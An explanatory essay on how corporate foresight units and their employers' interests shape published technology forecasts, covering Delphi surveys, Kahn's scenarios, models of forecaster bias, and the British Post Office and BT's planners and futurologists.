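# How companies' own foresight units shape the technology forecasts they publish

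## What is a corporate foresight unit, and why does it publish?

A corporate foresight unit is a team inside a company that studies the company's possible futures. Companies have called such teams long-range planning, business planning, group planning or futures research. Some telephone, oil and electrical companies set them up in the 1960s. AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable AI models, now employ people to do similar work. Most of what these teams write goes to managers. The rest reaches the public as expert opinion on a technology, from people who know it well and whose employer usually has something to sell.

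A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how likely it is, by a given date. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), a panel of experts gave an even chance of reliable weather forecasts by 1975. A scenario is a story of one possible future, which its writers don't claim is the most likely. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) summarises "Sustainable World", a scenario Shell's planners wrote in 1989, in which environmental concerns dominate politics, the energy business grows little and a turn to clean fuels remakes the industry. An outlook is a regularly published set of long-range projections. BP and ExxonMobil each publish one that projects the world's use of oil, gas and other fuels decades ahead. These projections depend on baseline assumptions, which are the conditions they hold fixed, such as governments keeping their present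 policies.

Readers can later check whether a dated forecast was right, which they mostly can't do with a scenario. But people in the field have never used the two words consistently. Gordon and Helmer used "forecasting" for mapping several possible futures and "predicting" for naming a single one. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, counts scenarios as forecasts too if the definition is broad enough. So a reader who finds either word in a company's report has to check what claims the text commits the company to.

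### The Delphi survey

The RAND Corporation, a California research organisation that began by working for the US Air Force, devised the Delphi survey in the late 1940s to collect expert opinion without holding a meeting. Gordon and Helmer's study made the method widely known. They thought meetings favour persuasive speakers, people who will not give up a position they have taken in public, and the majority opinion. They therefore kept their experts apart and sent them questionnaires in rounds, with each round reporting the group's answers from the previous one.

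They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least once, and divided them into six panels: scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires, roughly two months apart.

The first questionnaire asked for inventions and breakthroughs that were urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer reduced the answers to 49 items. In the second round, each expert estimated the probability that each item would happen in each of a series of future periods. The researchers used these estimates to work out the year by which each expert thought an item had a 50% chance of having happened. They then took the median of those years and the quartiles, which mark off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers. For reliable weather forecasts, the quartiles were 1972 and 1988.

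In the third round, the researchers told the panel that it had reached a reasonable consensus on ten items, including weather forecasts, and invited anyone who strongly disagreed to explain why. They pursued 17 of the other 39 items, reworded some of them, and asked panelists whose opinions differed from the majority's to give their reasons. In the fourth round, they sent everyone the majority view and the minority's reasons, and asked for dates again. The dates for two of the contested items changed as follows.

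| Item | Round 2: median (quartiles) | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical control over heredity | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Drugs that control personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

Some of the narrowing may have come from experts learning from one another, but the drugs question also changed. By the last round, the experts were dating a different development, the widespread and socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs to produce specific changes in personality. Gordon and Helmer could only conjecture how much the new wording had contributed to the narrowing. The panel's membership also changed between rounds. In addition, only dissenters were asked for reasons, so an expert without strong views had a small incentive to move towards the middle.

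Of the 82 respondents, 35 worked at RAND and another 7 were its consultants. Gordon and Helmer claimed no reliability for the results and listed the objections themselves: the results were sensitive to ambiguous questions, it was difficult to judge who was an expert, a prophecy might fulfil or defeat itself, and it was impossible to allow for the unexpected. They argued only that planners guess about the distant future anyway, and that a guess written down, explained and exposed to other experts is better than one nobody has examined.

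### Herman Kahn's scenarios

Scenario writing also came out of RAND, partly from impatience with calculation. Herman Kahn joined in 1947 as a mathematical physicist and became an expert in Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a probability by simulating a random process many times. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017), a history that draws on the archive of Kahn's later institute, describes his growing worry that analysts had to simplify a problem so much to make it computable that the answer was less useful than a sensible hunch about the real problem. He turned to stories for questions about war and politics. He borrowed the word "scenario" from the film industry, according to *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios* (Hughes, 2011).

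A scenario in Kahn's sense had to explain how a hypothetical situation might come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. In his first scenarios, he showed the Air Force different paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. According to Millett, Kahn had no use for probabilities and insisted that the scenarios were hypothetical.

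Kahn left no recipe that other people could simply follow, as Hughes points out, but *The Year 2000*, the book he published with Anthony Wiener in 1967, comes close to one:

1. List the trends that have already run for decades. Kahn and Wiener had thirteen, including population growth, the spread of secular attitudes and the accumulation of technical knowledge.
2. Carry the trends forward without interruption. The result was a "surprise-free" future that they called the Standard World.
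3. Change the assumptions and build other worlds beside it. Their "Canonical Variations" imagined a world more integrated than the standard one, more inward-looking, or in greater disarray.
4. For each world, work out which events and decisions could lead there.

Kahn and Wiener admitted that thirty-three years without surprises would itself be very surprising, and they offered the worlds as aids to discussion, though readers did not necessarily take them that way. Fosbrook finds that scholars have focused mostly on the Standard World, in which technical ingenuity overcomes poverty and scarcity, and have given the variations little attention. A reader who skips the variations is left with something very like an optimistic forecast.

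### Into the companies

Both methods reached business quickly. Helmer (1967), in *Analysis of the Future*, observed that private and public planners in the 1960s were planning further ahead and replacing hunches with deliberate analysis. TRW, an American technology manufacturer, began its own version of Delphi, called Probe, in 1965 and by June 1966 had a fifty-page document containing 401 forecasts. Day (1975), in *Delphi Research in the Corporate Environment*, calls Probe the best-known corporate case. Day worked in the planning group at the telephone company Bell Canada, which had run six Delphi studies. Gordon and Helmer left RAND and founded the Institute for the Future, which carried out studies for corporate clients.

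Kahn had left RAND in 1961 to start the Hudson Institute, which in May 1964 opened a Futures Program to companies for $5,000 to $25,000 each. Its first-year clients included IBM, Lockheed and Corning Glass International. Planners from General Electric and Shell also went to Kahn and, by Millett's account, changed the method they learned from him. Kahn's scenarios traced a chain of events, while the planners described alternative end states regardless of how the world reached them. General Electric's team attached rough probabilities to its four scenarios for the American consumer market in 1980, but Shell's team refused to use probabilities.

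By the early 1970s, a company could have its own staff study the future or pay outsiders to do it, and some did both. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, paid the Institute for the Future for a Delphi study of the telephone industry, which the institute had to publish under its rules. At about the same time, AT&T produced an internal study of communication needs in the seventies and eighties. The two studies are different kinds of evidence because the people who produce them have different access and incentives. An in-house unit can see the company's confidential research but depends on the company for salaries and promotion. A commissioned consultant usually knows less about the company and can publish under a name that looks more independent, but needs the next commission.

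It is hard to establish how much customers affect a consultant's picture of the future. The Spectator (1972) described Kahn's institute as depending largely on the support of big business. About a hundred corporations financed its Corporate Environment Program, and Fosbrook observes that the program's scenarios were less ambivalent than *The Year 2000* and leaned more towards straight-line growth and prosperity. The difference suggests that clients may have had some influence, but it is not evidence that any of them asked for optimism, since Kahn was already an optimist before the companies became involved.

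Executives' statements are a third source and need separate handling. A chief executive who tells an interviewer or a shareholders' meeting when a technology will arrive may be repeating the foresight unit's work, or may never have read it. The audience usually cannot tell which, and has no panel, list of trends or set of stated assumptions to inspect. But the statement commits the company more firmly than a planner's report does. People can also mistake a foresight unit's report for the company's position. Day complains that they kept treating Bell Canada's Delphi reports this way, even though the reports included an explicit disclaimer.

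### Where the unit sits and who reads it

Foresight units have no standard place in a company. The TRW managers who wrote about Probe described it as an aid to planning research and development. General Electric's scenarios came from a task force of the corporate executive staff, near the top of the company. Shell's planning team began in the exploration and production division and later worked for the managing directors. Wilkinson, a former member of Shell's scenario team, and Kupers, a former Shell executive, describe its scenarios as a link between strategy, risk management, public affairs and other functions.

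A unit's position in the company affects what it asks. Bell Canada's Business Planning group had to identify opportunities and threats over the next decade or two, and most of the people running its Delphi studies came from marketing. They began, as marketers do, by dividing the future into market segments. They chose education, medicine, business information and the home for their likely effect on demand for visual and data services, which Bell Canada sold. They also argued over who counted as an expert. For education and for business, they ran one panel of telecommunications specialists and another of people who worked in the field, to see whether the specialists knew as much about it. For home services, they debated whether housewives or professional planners were better judges.

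Senior managers are the first readers of a foresight unit's forecasts. Day also lists planners at other firms, who traded reports with Bell Canada; research laboratories looking for trends; and government commissions and task forces, for which his group prepared selected material. Telephone companies had a particular reason to take these government bodies seriously, because regulators supervised the companies and had begun to expect some of their planning data. A published forecast reaches more people. Investors use it to judge growth, customers to decide whether to buy now or wait, and recruits to choose an employer. Journalists use it because a predicted date is newsworthy.

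### What firms keep and what they publish

Many companies publish some of their scenarios and keep others for internal use. Millett (2011), in *Thinking long-term*, treats this as ordinary practice and describes the public scenarios as "thought leadership" and public relations. His example is Shell, which in 2008 published two energy scenarios reaching to 2050. Shell also prepared a scenario called "Recession & Recovery" that it did not publish, and this one influenced the company's decisions in 2009 and 2010.

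A gap of this kind may reflect competition rather than an attempt to hide an awkward truth, since firms pay for research to get ahead of rivals. Day shows how the Delphi method itself leads them to keep studies secret or publish a thinner version. Outside experts usually take part in return for a copy of the results, which they then pass on to colleagues, so a study that includes them seldom stays private. A company that wants secrecy has to use only its own staff and lose the independent view. If it mixes the two, its staff may base their estimates on confidential research, which the study's director then has to withhold from the outsiders, even where it would have settled the question.

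Firms give several reasons for publishing, some more disinterested than others. Day argues that shared planning information gives companies and public bodies a common basis for judging the social effects of a technology, and he considers this part of a company's responsibility. Firms also trade their reports for other people's. A survey of 77 large companies, cited by Wilkinson and Kupers, found that foresight work adds value in four ways. Three concern the firm's own ability to notice change, respond to it and learn, and the fourth is influence on other actors. Day was wary of the public relations department, which was tempted to hand the studies out as publicity. He feared that experts who had contributed in professional confidence would refuse to take part again, and that no one would trade for a report that anyone could have.

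Kahn's institute was more open than most companies about wanting its forecasts to influence people. Kahn, Brown and Martel wrote in *The First Task* that a persuasive image of a desirable and practical future is extremely important to morale and consensus. They added that they cared about this benefit only after convincing themselves that the image was true. There is no reason to doubt them, but people who hope a forecast is right may need less convincing. Sincere forecasters can therefore still be biased, in the sense that their errors lean in one direction on average, whether or not anyone intends it.

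To measure such a slant in a company's published forecasts, researchers would want to compare them with the forecasts staff gave their managers, but outsiders rarely can. Fosbrook found that companies prefer to commission their own histories and often deny scholars access to their archives, and had to piece together part of the history of corporate scenarios from papers in planners' basements and garages.

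## How can an employer's interests change a published forecast?

A company's interests can affect a forecast at any stage, from hiring the forecaster to writing the press release. This can happen in at least six ways, none of which requires anyone to write down a number they don't believe.

### The routes

The simplest way for an employer to influence its published forecasts is to choose which ones to release. Suppose a battery maker's planners write five studies of electric lorries, and the press office publishes the two that predict the fastest growth. The published pair leans towards fast growth even though every planner was sincere. The company misleads people if it presents the two studies as its best estimate, but not if it says they are two of five.

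A company also chooses what to forecast. A robot maker might forecast that household robots will be "on sale" by 2030, and count one model sold in one city as enough. The forecast may well come true, but readers who pictured a robot in most homes will have learned little from it. The end date matters too, since a product that will lose money for ten years looks better in a projection to 2050 than in one to 2035. Every forecaster has to choose a definition and an end date, and engineers naturally pick the milestone they are working towards. The choice becomes deceptive when the company knows that its audience understands the words differently.

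Forecasters have similar freedom in choosing baseline assumptions. A gas company might project demand to 2050 on the assumption that no government passes another climate law. Legislation is hard to forecast, and the company isn't being dishonest if it states the assumption. But several assumptions are usually defensible, and forecasters may, without noticing, choose the one that suits their employer.

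A company can hire and keep people who believe in its technology without anyone being dishonest. If a fusion start-up offers jobs to twenty physicists, those who think fusion power is forty years away go to work somewhere else. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, argues that even rational people are more likely to overestimate than underestimate the chances of the action they choose, because they choose the one they think most likely to succeed. This applies to an engineer choosing an employer. Promotion can add to the effect. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, cite evidence that stock analysts with a history of optimism had more successful careers, after allowing for accuracy.

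Employers can also reward statements that attract attention. A satellite company might, for example, promote an economist whose forecast made the evening news over a colleague whose forecast was more accurate. The promoted economist may believe the forecast or may have learned to exaggerate.

Finally, a company can withhold its model from critics. For example, an aircraft maker might publish a forecast of air travel in 2045 but refuse to show outside economists how it expects passengers to respond to fares. Secrecy makes errors harder for outsiders to find, so an error that suits the company is likely to last longer. Secrecy doesn't bias the forecast by itself, though, and the company may have customers' data to protect.

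An employer's interests can change a forecast without anyone being dishonest, except when the company publishes a figure it knows to be wrong, such as a launch date that a manager moved up after the engineers had settled on a later one. Even then it can be hard to tell whether the manager is being dishonest, because he or she may sincerely think the engineers are too cautious. *Economic Models of Optimism*, by Caballero and López-Pérez, reviews the research on optimistic beliefs and finds abundant evidence that people's preferences shape what they believe.

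### Why publicity pulls forecasters apart

*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) sets out a precise theory of what happens when employers reward attention. It aims to explain why many professional forecasters of the American economy publish figures far from the consensus (the average of everyone's forecasts), even though the consensus is more accurate than nearly all of them and anyone can copy it.

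They assume that the forecasters have the same information, agree on the probability of every outcome and know what the others are forecasting. In an earlier version of the paper, Laster and colleagues write a forecaster's pay as:

pay = base − s × (error)² + b × (share of the publicity)

A wrong forecast costs the employer money, and s measures how strongly the forecaster's pay depends on accuracy. Publicity worth a total of P is split equally among the firms that forecast the outcome exactly, and b measures how much of its value reaches the forecaster. In the published version, the reward for accuracy comes from intensive users, who monitor forecasters closely, and the publicity reward comes from occasional users, who go to whoever did best last time.

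A hypothetical example shows how forecasters can gain publicity by leaving the consensus. Suppose 100 forecasters agree that growth has a 40% chance of being 2% and a 10% chance of being 4%. If they all forecast 2%, each has a 40% chance of winning a hundredth of the publicity prize P, an expected 0.004P. One who switches to 4% has a 10% chance of winning all of it, an expected 0.1P, or 25 times as much. Others will follow until switching no longer helps, which happens when 40 forecast 2%, 10 forecast 4%, and the rest are spread over the other outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. Everyone can then expect 0.01P. So if only publicity counts, the published forecasts spread out to match the probabilities, even though every forecaster holds the same opinion.

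If only accuracy counts, everyone forecasts the mean. Between these extremes, the number of forecasters who choose a value x is:

n(x) = P f(x) / (k + r x²)

Here x is the distance from the mean, f(x) is its probability, r is s divided by b, and k is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1. A larger r, meaning more weight on accuracy, makes forecasts far from the mean less common. When employers differ, the ones that care most about publicity publish the forecasts farthest from the mean, in both directions.

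Laster and colleagues tested this on *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a newsletter that collects forecasts of US economic growth. They used the year-ahead forecasts from twenty December issues, a total of 1,197 from 129 firms. They expected industrial corporations to stay closest to the consensus because they use forecasts mainly for their own planning, and independent forecasters to stray furthest because they need to be noticed.

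| Type of employer | Firms | Average distance from consensus (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial corporations | 18 | 0.37 |
| Banks | 30 | 0.41 |
| Econometric modelling firms | 12 | 0.43 |
| Other (publications, agencies, insurers and so on) | 17 | 0.45 |
| Securities firms | 14 | 0.52 |
| Independent forecasters | 38 | 0.82 |

The type of employer accounted for 10% of the variation in these distances. Mitchell and Pearce found a similar contrast between independent forecasters and those at financial institutions in the Wall Street Journal's panel of economists, which forecasts interest rates and exchange rates. The result is therefore probably not specific to one newsletter, but it has other possible explanations. People with unusual opinions may be more likely to set up on their own, or independent forecasters may be overconfident.

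The more important result for company forecasts is that the type of employer explained less than 1% of the variation when Laster and colleagues let deviations above and below the consensus cancel out. Forecasters at publicity-seeking firms were further from the consensus, but they weren't systematically more optimistic. Takatoshi Ito had earlier found that exchange-rate forecasts leaned towards whatever would benefit the forecaster's employer, a pattern he called "wishful expectations". Laster and colleagues don't claim to have refuted this. Ito could separate importers from exporters, who want opposite things from the dollar–yen rate, but the categories Laster and colleagues used don't separate firms that gain a lot from economic growth from firms that gain little.

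In the model, forecasters get publicity only if they turn out to be right a year later, whereas a technology company that forecasts twenty years ahead gets its headlines on the day of publication. Laster and colleagues mention a similar idea, the "Rolodex hypothesis", in which journalists keep calling people with extreme views whether or not those people prove correct. A surprisingly early date is probably better than a late one for both news coverage and sales, so these incentives may well push company forecasts only toward earlier dates.

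### Herding

Forecasters also have reason to keep their forecasts close to one another's, because being wrong is safer when others are wrong too. This is called herding. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, suggests herding as one reason the established energy forecasters all expect oil and gas to keep dominating the world's energy supply.

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that concern for reputation can push a forecast towards the accepted view even when there are no rivals to copy. Suppose the public expects a technology in 2040, and a forecaster has private evidence that, taken alone, points to 2030. If the two deserve equal weight, the honest forecast is 2035, and an audience that assumes honesty can infer that the private evidence pointed to 2030. But the forecaster expects the technology in about 2035, so evidence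 pointing to 2030 will probably look poor in hindsight. The forecaster's reputation would benefit if people thought the evidence had pointed to 2035. To give that impression, the forecaster publishes 2037.5, halfway between 2035 and 2040.

Shading a forecast works only on people who take forecasts at face value. If the audience understands the incentive, the shading fails, and forecasters can credibly convey only something rough, such as "sooner than you think". The forecasts are then less informative, but they aren't biased towards the accepted date.

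Ottaviani and Sørensen also analyze a contest in which the closest forecast among many competitors wins a prize. The forecaster in the example would publish a date of about 2034, earlier than the honest forecast of 2035, because fewer rivals would share a win there. To arrive at that date, the forecaster raises the weight on private evidence from 0.5 to 0.62. The reasoning is the same as in Laster and colleagues, except that the forecasters here have different information.

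Most of the studies that Ottaviani and Sørensen review find exaggeration rather than herding. Marinovic and colleagues estimated the exaggeration in *Business Week*'s annual survey of growth forecasts between 1972 and 2004. Forecasters gave their private information a weight of 0.27, about twice the warranted 0.13, although overconfidence would produce the same figures. The evidence on stock analysts is more mixed, and some studies find that inexperienced analysts herd more. Closely bunched forecasts don't prove herding, since people with little private information will honestly agree. In a laboratory experiment, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, found that people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, as the reputational theory predicts.

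In their basic form, neither the publicity theory nor the reputational one predicts that forecasts will be too optimistic on average. Marinovic and colleagues get that result only after they add a reward for biasing forecasts in a particular direction. In their model, the bias grows as the forecaster's own information improves and shrinks as public information improves. On this account, a company that knows far more than anyone else about an obscure technology has the most room to bias its forecast. But they also cite a study suggesting that analysts with a personal reputation to protect were less prone to conflicts of interest.

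### How sincere forecasts can lean

Selection can bias published forecasts even if no forecaster responds to a reward. Suppose ten firms each make a sincere estimate of when a technology will arrive. The estimates come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 years and a mean of 2040, which is when the technology will actually arrive. Only the most optimistic firm thinks the product is worth building, and only the firm that builds it publishes a forecast. The lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. The expected published date is therefore 2040 − 1.54 × 5, or about 2032, nearly eight years too early.

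| Firms that made an estimate | Expected date from the most optimistic one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2040 |
| 2 | 2037 |
| 5 | 2034 |
| 10 | 2032 |

The bias toward early dates grows with the number of firms that considered the technology, including those that decided against it and said nothing. Readers can seldom count these firms, so it is hard to know how much to correct for the bias. A second published forecast may not help much. The second most optimistic of the ten firms would on average forecast 2035, so readers would see two forecasts that roughly agree but are both years too early.

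Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe the same effect in business decisions. In their example, three projects are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst makes an unbiased estimate of each with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the project that looks best will appear to be worth 0.85. A post on a statistics blog, *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), points out that the decision may still be right, and that the mistake is to believe the estimate. Thaler (1988) describes the effect in an auction experiment, where the average winning bid was $10.01 for a prize worth $8, even though the bidders as a group had underestimated its value.

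The eight years in the example are correct only if the firms disagree solely because of independent errors. If the optimistic firm expects an early date because its engineers have solved a problem that the other nine could not, its forecast is more credible. The firm could also reduce its error by asking why nobody else wants to build the product.

### Three tests for bias

A firm's interests may have affected its forecasts if its errors favour those interests more than disinterested forecasters' errors do. If a solar company and a university group both forecast the price of solar panels for twenty years, and the company's forecasts are too low by a wider margin, its interests are a plausible reason.

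This test has a weakness, because one-sided errors can have innocent causes. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* offers a simple one, that some errors do more harm than others. An electricity company that fears blackouts more than idle power stations may sensibly forecast high demand, while a university group has no such reason to. The evidence may also be thinner than it seems, because a single recession can make every forecast in a period too high. Forecasters with no stake in the outcome are hard to find, and they may copy those who have one. A forecast that helps bring about what it predicts may also leave no error to measure.

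Another test is whether the published view differs from the internal one. In *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014) ran a similar test without access to internal files. They compared stock analysts' recommendations to buy or sell a share with the same analysts' forecasts of the company's earnings. An analyst who is sincerely too optimistic should be too positive in both. One who wants to please the company's management or tempt small investors into buying may recommend the share strongly but give a less optimistic earnings forecast. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that this second pattern was common and was associated with signs of a conflict of interest. Long (2014), in a digest of the paper, reports that it was stronger among affiliated analysts, whose employers typically have other business with the company.

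A difference between a company's internal and published forecasts is good evidence of strategy, but the absence of one proves little. In the 2009 version of their paper, Malmendier and Shanthikumar attribute sincere over-optimism to self-selection or credulity, and a company whose forecasters are sincerely over-optimistic will tell its managers the same thing it tells the public. Internal forecasts can also be slanted if employees adjust them to suit the boss. Anonymous surveys may not reveal what forecasters really think, as economists have hoped, because according to Marinovic and colleagues, forecasters often seem to submit the figures they have already prepared for publication.

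The remaining test is whether a forecast changes when the employer's interests change but the evidence does not. If an engineering group sells its nuclear division in March and halves its nuclear power forecast in September, with no news from the industry in between, the sale is the most obvious explanation. Marinovic and colleagues cite a study that used mergers between stockbrokers in roughly this way. A merger changes how many analysts compete to cover a company without changing the company's prospects, and the study found that analysts' forecasts were less biased where there was more competition.

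Such clear cases are rare. The engineering group may have sold the division because its planners had already lost faith in nuclear power, and its nuclear enthusiasts probably left with the division. The test also can't distinguish deliberate slanting from wishful thinking. In Mayraz's model (*Priors and Desires*, 2008), people's beliefs depend partly on what they stand to gain, so a forecaster could change a forecast after the sale and be sincere both times.

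## What did Britain's telephone planners and futurologists forecast, and for whom?

The British Post Office ran the country's telephones as a state monopoly from 1912 until 1981, when the government moved them into a new corporation, British Telecom (BT), and let competitors in. Its forecasters are unusually easy to study because many of their reports survive in BT's archives. Jacob Ward's *Computing the Long Range* draws on these reports to follow the Post Office's Long Range Planning Department from 1966 to 1981. BT's later futurologists mainly left published lists of predictions with expected dates, which journalists repeated.

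### Inventing the future

In 1965 the Post Office hired McKinsey, an American consultancy, to review its organisation. The consultants recommended a planning department for telecommunications, which would plan six to fifteen years ahead and carry out studies looking thirty years ahead. The Post Office set up a unit the next year. It renamed the unit the Long Range Planning Department in 1969, when the Post Office left the civil service and became a state-owned corporation.

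Roy Harris, the chief systems designer, wrote the unit's founding document in 1967. He thought the main purpose of planning was "to invent the future, not to predict it", and he listed technologies, from videophones to remote computing, that the Post Office should research and then provide. The Post Office had some reason to think this way because, as a monopoly, it decided what customers could have and didn't have to guess what they would choose, as a firm with competitors would. Some of its forecasts might therefore come true because it acted on them.

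The Post Office also had a monopoly to protect. Donald Davies, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, had developed packet switching, which splits data into short blocks that share a line with other traffic, instead of holding a line open for each connection. Packet-switched networks could have competed with the Post Office's plan to carry data over ordinary telephone lines, and by 1967 this worried James Merriman, the Post Office's engineer-in-chief. He wanted a single digital network, run by computers, for speech, data and video, and he put Harris in charge of planning it.

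Ward concludes that the planners' inventive approach meant designing systems that would preserve the monopoly. There was also an engineering case for the plan, since the telephone network already reached customers all over the country. The planners were right that speech, data and video would share a network, but that network is the internet, which uses packet switching.

Harris's document included a videophone called Viewphone, a desktop set with a loudspeaking telephone and a screen measuring 7 by 5½ inches. In a 1969 report, the planners called it "virtually certain" that demand would arise, citing rising incomes, growing advantages for business and continuing technical progress. They knew that AT&T's Picturephone had failed in America, but attributed this entirely to the public not being ready.

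The forecast had no date, so it could hardly be proved wrong. Even if sales were poor, the planners could always say that customers weren't ready yet.

In 1972 the Post Office began an internal trial of Viewphone between its telecommunications headquarters in central London and its research station in the north-west of the city. According to the 1976 write-up, users showed little enthusiasm and did not think that seeing each other improved communication. The picture was out of focus on many calls, and people mainly used the screen to send written material.

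Commercial development seems to have stopped there, but BT kept using Viewphone as a showpiece through the 1980s. A 1988 article in its company magazine called it an "important new service", five years before BT launched its first videophone. The contrast between the trial report and the magazine suggests that BT said one thing privately and another publicly, but the two are twelve years apart, and someone at BT may have sincerely thought that better equipment would change users' minds.

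Ward still regards Viewphone as a success for the department because it helped keep the Post Office committed to the integrated network, though persuading an employer is a different skill from forecasting demand.

### The telephone exchange model

J. S. Whyte, who had worked on computing policy at the Treasury, took over the department in 1969. One of his first projects was a computer simulation to work out how quickly the Post Office should replace its electromechanical telephone exchanges, which connected calls using moving parts, with electronic ones. The program calculated the cost of each replacement strategy year by year for thirty years. It used discounted cash flow analysis, which gives less weight to money spent or saved later. Every strategy Whyte tried was worth the cost, and the faster ones did better.

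These results depended on what the new exchanges would cost and how many calls they could handle. Whyte used exactly the figures that one supplier, the American-owned STC, had quoted for its new TXE4 exchange, because he thought TXE4 was the only electronic exchange that could do the job. But STC wanted the order, and the simulation assumed that the Post Office would buy STC's exchange. It could therefore help the Post Office decide how fast to buy TXE4 exchanges, but not whether another supplier's would be better.

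The Post Office's board approved the purchase in April 1971. Later that year Whyte became head of the department planning the changeover. Two British suppliers, GEC and Plessey, learned of the plan in September and protested that the Post Office had overlooked the electromechanical exchange they had developed together. Arnold Weinstock, GEC's chairman, objected to basing a major investment on computer simulation alone. Whyte answered that the model "cannot of itself come to conclusions or take decisions". Newspapers reported the dispute, and the prime minister, Edward Heath, asked for proper scrutiny of what the Financial Times called the "giant computer model".

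Whyte gave the reviewers reports on how the model worked but did not let them use or test it. A Cambridge reviewer commissioned by Plessey concluded that the model could be "substantially improved". Whyte replied that the review strongly supported what the Post Office had done, even if its author hadn't always realised this. The Cabinet Office's policy staff thought the model "basically sound" and said the Post Office should keep the final say over exchanges. Treasury officials decided that a different mathematical technique would not have served better, "unless we have been seriously misled". The minister responsible for telecommunications cited the reviews when he backed TXE4 in 1973.

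The Treasury's reservation matters more than its approval. Reviewers who have only a description of a model can check its reasoning, but they can't test whether the result holds at a higher price for TXE4. Ward's evidence shows that Whyte's secrecy helped turn the reviews into endorsements, but not that the model was wrong. Few technical details survive, and GEC and Plessey would have had a reason to complain about any model that favoured a rival.

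### From monopoly to market

The department's staff sometimes took a gloomy view of the future their employer was planning. At a 1969 conference on cities in the year 2000, Whyte imagined people who rarely left home because they could work, shop, study and find entertainment by turning knobs and dials. He called this a "bleak mechanistic prospect", although it looks a lot like life with the network his department was planning. Ward thinks such warnings helped the Post Office distance itself from public fears of computerised state control. Whyte may also have meant them, since he repeated them in many publications and talks.

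In 1974 the department began to forecast economic and social change. Government limits on prices had pushed the Post Office into loss, and Whyte's successor, Alex Reid, had directed research on the social effects of telecommunications. Of the 37 reports the department wrote before 1974, 32 were about technology. From then on, about 40% were economic or social forecasts, 25% were telecommunications forecasts, and the rest combined the two. Joan Glover, a sociologist, used interviews and questionnaires to forecast that networked computers would let professional, managerial and clerical staff work from home. Her forecast has held up well, but Ward can't tell how much the new forecasts influenced policy.

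By 1976 the government looked likely to separate telephones from the post, and the department asked David Probert, a Cambridge researcher, to model the telephone business as a whole. He used system dynamics, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for simulating how the parts of a system affect one another over time. His first model let planners change up to ten inputs and follow up to 180 results over thirty years. In 1979 he added crises, such as a recession or a severe limit on price rises. When the government announced in 1980 that the monopoly would end, Probert responded with a model that divided demand for terminals, connections and services between BT and its competitors.

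He used the last model mainly to teach managers, in seminars and drop-in clinics, how uncertain demand for a new service could be, with coloured graphs to make the results easier to follow. "Competition and diversity are ideas of the future", he announced. BT's board wanted competition because it would bring more freedom from government financial controls. Many employees did not want it, and some engineers refused to connect competitors' lines. Ward sees the model as part of management's campaign to win staff over. At a weekend seminar for senior managers in November 1980, eleven years after Whyte had been warning about machine control, BT's head economics adviser suggested that computing could go together with "small government".

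So the department's forecasts changed as its employer's interests changed, but the timing alone can't show that BT's interests were responsible. By late 1980 the planners knew that competitors were coming, and leaving them out would have been bad forecasting. The department also had new staff and new methods.

### BT's futurologists

Ian Pearson was BT's futurologist from 1991 to 2007. He worked at its research laboratories, where Peter Cochrane became head of research in 1993. By 1998, when Cochrane published *A Glimpse of the Future (a web of unnatural laws)*, the laboratories employed 660 researchers and 6,000 development engineers. He and Pearson had written papers together since 1992, according to Cochrane's list of *Publications*, and in January 1995 they published "200 futures for 2020" in an engineering journal. BT published updated lists over the next decade, first as a technology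 calendar and then as the Technology Timeline.

Pearson and Neild described the lists as an aid to planning. In *Technology Timeline*, Pearson (2000) wrote that guessing about 2020 was "always fun" and argued that anyone who knows how fast technologies are developing can anticipate what will become possible and plan with a better picture of future life, though many things will still turn out differently. Ian Neild, who edited the 2005 edition, said in BT's announcement, *BT’s Technology Timeline predicts what the next 50 years hold*, that the timeline would help organisations design products for future customers. He added that studying the future of education or lifestyles would affect how BT developed its broadband network.

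The lists also fitted the image BT wanted to present to customers. Company officials said BT no longer saw itself as a telecommunications company but as a "technology partner", according to *British Researchers Plan Future Electronic Society*, an interview with Cochrane from around 2000 by AFCEA, an American association for military communications. BT regularly invited customers into its laboratories. It also ran war games in which three of a customer's top employees and three BT experts designed an imaginary company to put the customer out of business. A reputation for knowing the future would have helped BT sell services like these.

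The predictions brought BT a good deal of press coverage. Tech Monitor, a computing news service, reported BT scientists' predictions for 2020, and The Independent ran a profile of Cochrane, who also wrote for The Daily Telegraph and The Sunday Times in 1993. In 2005 Pearson told The Observer that computers might become conscious and that an aeroplane could have emotions, such as a fear of crashing. The coverage kept BT in the papers as a leading technology company, but its value to BT is hard to judge, and it may not have sold many telephone lines.

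Some of the optimism in the lists may have come from outside BT. Neild and Pearson compiled the 2005 edition from scientific and technical reports from around the world, according to Elon University, which keeps a collection of old predictions. Researchers tend to publicise work they expect to succeed, so a list based on their reports may lean towards early dates, whoever compiles it.

### Was BT right 80 to 90% of the time?

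In the 2005 announcement, BT reported that its first timeline, from the early 1990s, was 80 to 90% accurate, though that percentage depends on what BT counted as a success. The successes it named included text messages, spam and search engines.

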